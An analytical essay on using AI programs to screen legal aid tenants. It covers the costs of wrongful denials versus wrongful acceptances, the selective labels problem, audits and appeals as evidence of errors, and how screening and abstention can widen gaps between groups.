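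The cost is lower still because not everyone who is accepted gets a lawyer. If 29% of accepted tenants get full representation, and advice alone changes nothing, the average cost falls from 20 to about 6. That is probably too low, since advice must help some people, and the 29% covers every kind of legal problem. Still, an office shouldn't apply the result of a trial of full representation to everyone it accepts.

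LSC cites more than 50 studies that put the average return on a dollar of legal aid at $7. Even if that average is right, an office can't use it to choose among applicants. The Massachusetts trials suggest the benefit can vary a lot between groups of eligible tenants.

### When accepting one person displaces another

The calculations so far treat each applicant separately, as if the office could accept everyone who qualifies. Suppose instead that it has 100 places and 200 qualified applicants, roughly the national ratio. If the screener wrongly denies ten of them, those ten bear the full harm of being denied, but ten other qualified applicants take their places and receive help they would otherwise have missed. The office still helps 100 people and turns away 100.

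A wrongful acceptance is much worse when places are scarce, because it takes a place that a qualified person would have had. It can then do as much harm as a wrongful denial does in an office with room for everyone. If each lost place counts as 20 units of harm, a wrongful acceptance counts as 20 instead of 4. The argument for accepting tenants whose eligibility is doubtful, which is strong when places are plentiful, is therefore much weaker here.

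To help as much as possible, the office should fill its places with the applicants who have the highest

$$p_i\,b_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that applicant $i$ qualifies and $b_i$ is how much the help would benefit them if they do. Suppose a lawyer would raise the chance of keeping a home by 33 percentage points for the tenant with the Friday deadline, and by 10 points for another tenant who has a 90% chance of qualifying. The expected gains are 13.2 and 9 points. The first tenant should get the place, despite being less likely to qualify.

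Asking first is better still if there is time. If the office checks whether the first tenant qualifies and gives the place to the second if not, the expected gain rises to 13.2 + 0.6 × 9 = 18.6 points. A question that was barely worth sending when the office could accept everyone can become valuable when accepting an unqualified tenant would waste a place.

Ranking applicants by expected benefit is risky. The few trials disagree about how much lawyers help, and none provides a reliable estimate for an individual. A program trained to predict benefit might also rank people lower because their cases are complicated or they explain themselves badly. First come, first served avoids those predictions, but it favours people who have time to wait on hold. A lottery among applicants with similar needs is fairer in that respect, and it also produces evidence about what the help achieves.

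AI might double the number of interviews without adding any lawyers. If the lawyers can take 50 cases a week, raising interviews from 100 to 200 a week lets the office choose its clients from a larger group, but another 100 people a week will be interviewed and get no lawyer.

Staff running the pilots have noticed this problem. Paladin reports that Mid-Missouri's staff asked whether accepting applications around the clock would overwhelm them. In Virginia, managing attorneys can stop taking a type of case when they have too many, according to Citizen Portal. This protects existing clients but turns away everyone else with that type of problem, however strong or urgent their case.

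More money would ease the shortage. LSC received $540 million for 2026, according to The Indiana Citizen, and requested $2.1 billion for 2027, which it estimates would be enough to help every eligible applicant. The White House instead proposed closing LSC and asked for $21 million to wind it down, Law360 reported.

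## Finding wrongful denials and seeing who bears them

A legal aid office usually finds out when it has accepted a tenant who doesn't qualify, because the interview reveals an income over the limit or a lawyer reads the file and finds no case. But a qualified tenant who is denied usually goes away, and nothing in the records distinguishes that denial from a correct one.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same imbalance at a small-loans company that wanted to test a program on its past decisions. If loan officers had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. If they had refused a loan that the program would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore detect its officers' bad approvals, which mostly hurt the lender,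 but not their wrongful denials, which hurt applicants.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a name Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the true answer for a past case, and earlier decisions determine which cases have one. In their main example, judges release some defendants on bail, and the court learns only for those defendants whether they fail to return for a hearing.

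### Retraining on accepted cases

A program can't correct a mistake if the mistake prevents it from getting the evidence it would need to do so. Suppose an office without reviewers gets 1,000 applications, and its program badly underrates tenants who live in motels.

| | Apartment tenants | Motel tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Applicants who really qualify | 540 | 40 |
| Program's estimate of the chance of qualifying | 50% | 2% |
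| Decision | Accept | Deny |
| Cases in which the office learns the true answer | 900 | 0 |
| Estimate after retraining | 60% | 2% |

Retraining corrects the estimate for apartment tenants but leaves the estimate for motel tenants at 2%, because the office denied all of them and has no answers to learn from. (A real program might apply some of what it learned about apartments to motels, but it would still have no evidence about motels.) Every thousand applications therefore brings another 40 wrongful denials. The records show 360 wrongful acceptances and no wrongful denials, so a manager who relied on these records would probably make the rules stricter.

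The result is worse if the office records every denial as correct. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines this problem in fraud detection, where a bank that blocks a new account never finds out whether the customer was a fraudster. If the bank trains its next program to treat the block as proof of fraud, it can believe that it blocks 5% of honest customers when the true share is much higher. In the tenants' case, the estimate for motels would fall to 0%, and the program would appear to be right about all 100.

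More rounds of retraining don't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from where retraining on everyone's outcomes would end, even if applicants never change their behavior in response to the program.

An analyst could try to infer the missing answers from accepted tenants with similar files, but this can't work for the motel tenants because the office accepted none of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that people whom human deciders find very easy to reject never appear in the labelled data.

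The inference can also fail if staff knew something that the file omits. Suppose an intake worker denied a tenant after hearing on the phone that the landlord had dropped the case. An accepted tenant with an identical file is a poor guide to whether the denied tenant qualified. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such situations the data can narrow the range of possible results, but narrowing it to one result requires further assumptions.

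### Comparing one screener with another

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose an office assigns cases at random, and a lenient worker accepts 80 of 100 tenants while a strict one accepts 60 of 100. An analyst takes the lenient worker's 80, drops the 20 that the program rates least likely to qualify, and counts how many of the remaining 60 qualified. If 50 did, compared with 45 of the strict worker's 60, the program's ranking looks better than the strict worker's judgment. But the analyst still learns nothing about the 20 tenants the lenient worker denied.

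An office can learn more from a randomized trial, using a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains. Suppose staff working alone screen 1,000 tenants and accept 400 qualified ones, while staff using a program screen another 1,000 and accept 430 qualified ones. Random assignment makes the number of qualified tenants about the same in both groups, so the program prevented about 30 wrongful denials, though nobody knows how many remain.

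The trial provides less information about a program that would decide alone. If the program would accept ten tenants whom staff denied, anywhere from none to all ten might qualify. With the illustrative costs, accepting them could lower the total cost by as much as 200 or raise it by as much as 40.

### Auditing a random sample of denials

A more direct remedy is to fully investigate a random sample of denials. The US health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many people get their Medicare coverage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it.

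In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General had experts review 247 denials from 15 large insurers during one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,600 requests that week. The insurers reversed only about a fifth of those denials within three months.

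The true figure may be higher, because one doctor could confirm that a denial was right, but only a panel of three could find that the treatment was necessary. Some of these denials may have been permissible, though. Insurers are allowed to use their own additional criteria, and the inspectors found the official guidance too vague to determine which criteria went too far.

The audit also revealed causes of wrongful denials. One insurer denied a drug request for lacking records of the patient's earlier treatment, but the records were already in the file. Another insurer, asked about one denied payment, discovered a software error that may have affected 163 more. An office that finds one wrongful denial should therefore look for others with the same cause.

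A clean audit is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a legal aid office has denied 10,000 tenants, reviews 300 of them at random and finds no errors. If 1% of all the denials were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

By the usual 95% standard, the office can rule out only wrongful denial rates above about 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 people could still have been wrongly denied. As a rule of thumb, a sample of $n$ cases with no wrongful denials rules out rates above about $3/n$. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 reviews that find no wrongful denials.

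Even if only 1% of denials are wrong, the failure can be serious, because those denials may be a large share of qualified applicants. If the office accepted 200 qualified tenants and wrongly denied 100, it turned away a third of everyone who qualified.

The audit's accuracy also depends on its reviewers. If they wrongly judge 10% of unqualified tenants to be qualified, they will report about 30 of 300 correct denials as wrongful. Reviewers who know that the program denied every case they see may instead defer to it and miss wrongful denials. The office can reduce both problems by having two people judge each case separately and by mixing in some accepted cases without marking them.

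### Calling people who were denied

The inspectors mostly worked from the records the insurers sent them. Rereading the same file is often not enough for an incomplete case, so the office has to contact the tenant or check other records.

Many people will not answer. Suppose the office calls 300 denied tenants, 180 answer, and 9 of those turn out to qualify. That is 5% of those who answered, but the rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 120 qualify, to 43%, if all of them do. People who have just lost their homes may be especially hard to reach. The office would probably learn more from repeated attempts to reach 50 people than from one call each to 300.

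If staff make the calls a month after the denials, they may find that a tenant qualified but has already been evicted. An office can avoid this by selecting cases for audit before it sends the denials, so that any qualified tenant in the sample still gets help.

### Accepting some cases at random

An office can also accept a few of the tenants it would normally deny and see whether they qualify. With the illustrative costs and no reviewers, the cutoff for accepting is about a 17% chance of qualifying. For a tenant with a 15% chance, the average cost is 3.4 for accepting and 3.0 for denying, so accepting that tenant as a test adds only 0.4.

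However, experiments near the cutoff won't reveal the program's mistake about motel tenants, because it gives them only a 2% chance of qualifying. If that estimate is right, the expected loss from accepting one of them is about 3.5 higher than from denying them. The office could instead accept one in 50 of the tenants whom the program confidently rejects. Out of 1,000 motel tenants, it would accept 20, and fewer than one would be expected to qualify. If eight did, the estimate would clearly be wrong.

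*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from a German company that tried this by giving 1,967 customers loans without scoring them first. These customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of those accepted through the company's usual screening. The screening was therefore useful, but the experiment was expensive. An experiment in legal aid can be much cheaper, because an interview is often enough to show whether a tenant qualifies.

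Such data seem most useful for checking a program. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested credit models on randomized-trial data that represented all applicants. Guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and training on the guesses improved the models only modestly. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising.

*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a program that deliberately selects some job applicants for whom its predictions are uncertain. The paper estimates that the program would more than double the share of interviews that lead to a hire and double the number of interviews for under-represented minorities. A standard program trained on past interviews had a similar estimated hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The estimates come from archived data, which contain no outcomes for people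 the company never interviewed, so the study also had to work around the selective labels problem.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals are the easiest evidence of wrongful denials to gather because applicants choose which decisions get reviewed. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

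People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. The table shows two invented situations with 1,000 denials each.

| | 130 denials are wrong | 900 denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied people who appeal | 60 of 130 | 60 of 900 |
| Correctly denied people who appeal | 15 of 870 | 15 of 100 |
| Appeals that succeed | 60 of 75 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |

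The two insurers have identical appeal statistics, although one is wrong seven times as often as the other. The first column resembles Medicare Advantage in 2019, when people appealed 7.5% of denials and more than 80% of appeals succeeded. In the inspectors' random sample from June of that year, only 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules.

A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor later supplied. In that case, it would probably have been better for the screener to ask for the document than to deny the request.

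Overturn rates also vary too much to be a general measure of accuracy. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. The rate was 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to ASHE, a health care trade body. A low rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that appeal reviewers are strict.

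The nursing facility figures give a useful minimum for wrongful denials. People appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed about 17% of all the denials. Nobody reviewed the 82% that weren't appealed, and the inspectors raised concerns about those.

Appeals correct some errors, so an office should offer them even though they are a poor measure of wrongful denials. But they help least when a deadline is close, and a tenant who thinks the denial is final may not appeal.

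### Whose files have gaps

A rule that treats every blank the same can wrongly deny a larger share of one group than another. Suppose 10% of qualified English speakers and 30% of qualified Spanish speakers leave a blank on the form, and 60% of those in each group fill it in when asked. If the office denies those who don't, it wrongly denies 4% of the qualified English speakers and 12% of the qualified Spanish speakers.

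Language is a likely cause of such gaps in medicine. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, cite research showing that emergency clinicians routinely underuse professional interpreters. Their own study covered 74,564 visits by children with behavioral or mental health problems to 15 US emergency departments. They compared the urgency ratings with the care each child later received, and classed 8.5% of the visits as undertriage and 57% as overtriage.

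The odds of undertriage rather than a correct rating were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children and 1.28 times as high for Black children. They were 1.31 times as high for families who preferred Spanish as for those who preferred English. For example, odds 1.46 times as high would raise an undertriage rate of 20% to about 27%.

These figures adjust for the hospital, the child's age, the time of arrival and other circumstances. Before adjustment, undertriage rates were almost equal, at 8.1% for Hispanic, 8.3% for Black and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment, Hispanic and Black children seem to have been undertriaged more often than White children in similar circumstances. The rates differed by language even before adjustment, at 10.4% for Spanish and 8.3% for English.

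Other results fit the idea that missing information leads to errors. Children aged 5 to 9, who are probably less able to explain what is wrong, had higher odds of both undertriage and overtriage than those aged 10 to 14. Children who had visited for a similar problem in the past year, and so had a recent record, had lower odds of undertriage. The study can't establish that missing information caused the errors, and Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest clinician bias and systemic racism as explanations. Black children had higher odds of overtriage too, possibly because staff perceived them as older or more aggressive than they were.

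The measure could be biased. It is based partly on the tests and treatment a child received, so if staff gave some children too little care, those children's low urgency ratings would look correct even if they were too low. A legal aid office has the same problem if it judges its screener by which tenants its lawyers later chose to help.

A difference in denial rates is weaker evidence than a difference in wrongful denials. The inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care and 11% of everyone else's. The gap warrants investigation, but the residents' requests may have differed in ways that justified more denials.

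An audit needs enough cases from each group to detect such differences. If a sample of 300 denials contains no wrongful ones but only 30 involve Spanish speakers, the wrongful-denial rate among all Spanish speakers' denials could still be almost 10%. The office should sample more heavily from small groups and then weight the results to get the overall rate.

### How abstaining can widen a gap

Abstaining does not always protect people whose cases the program finds difficult. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose in all five as the programs abstained more, but accuracy for the groups where it was lowest generally rose less than for the others, or even fell.

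In one of the text collections, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a collection of face photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the program abstained more.

This happens because abstaining removes the cases the program is unsure about, while the worst groups contain many cases where it is confident and wrong. One collection had X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A program can learn to look for the tube, and may then confidently miss the fluid in patients without one, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis. The motel tenants at 2% are in the same position.

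Jones and colleagues got better results from programs trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstaining. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires knowing each past case's group, and an office may not have recorded its applicants' language or housing.

Most of the groups in these tests weren't demographic, so the results show how abstaining can widen a gap but not how large the gap would be for any particular community. The results also cover only the cases the programs decided. If careful reviewers handle a group's other cases, its members could still be better off overall.

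### Whether people do any better

People made every triage decision in the study of children's visits, so one could fairly object that an AI screener might only repeat what human screeners already do, or even do better. Hoffmann and colleagues mention early evidence that AI tools can make triage more equal, but warn that they could also reinforce human bias. An office should therefore compare a program with its own staff rather than with a perfect screener.

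That comparison is mostly missing. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed four studies of patient-facing triage tools. None compared accuracy between demographic groups, although some had collected data that would have allowed it.

Human bias is also hard to measure. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* compares how often judges release White and Black defendants who pose the same risk of misconduct. Misconduct records exist only for released defendants, so the study relies on differences in leniency between judges. In its hypothetical example, a judge releases almost everyone, so the outcomes of nearly all that judge's defendants would be known.

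Replacing many screeners with one program removes those differences. If one intake worker denies a motel tenant, a more lenient worker at the next office might accept the tenant, which would be evidence that the first worker was wrong. If every office uses the same program, they all deny the tenant, and none gets that evidence.

One advantage of a program is that an office can rerun it on old cases. Staff can give it the same message in English and Spanish and see whether the decision changes, before any tenant depends on the answer. A person who has just read the English version can't judge the Spanish one afresh. This test would detect a program that treats the two languages differently, but not one that wrongly denies Spanish speakers because their messages contain fewer facts.
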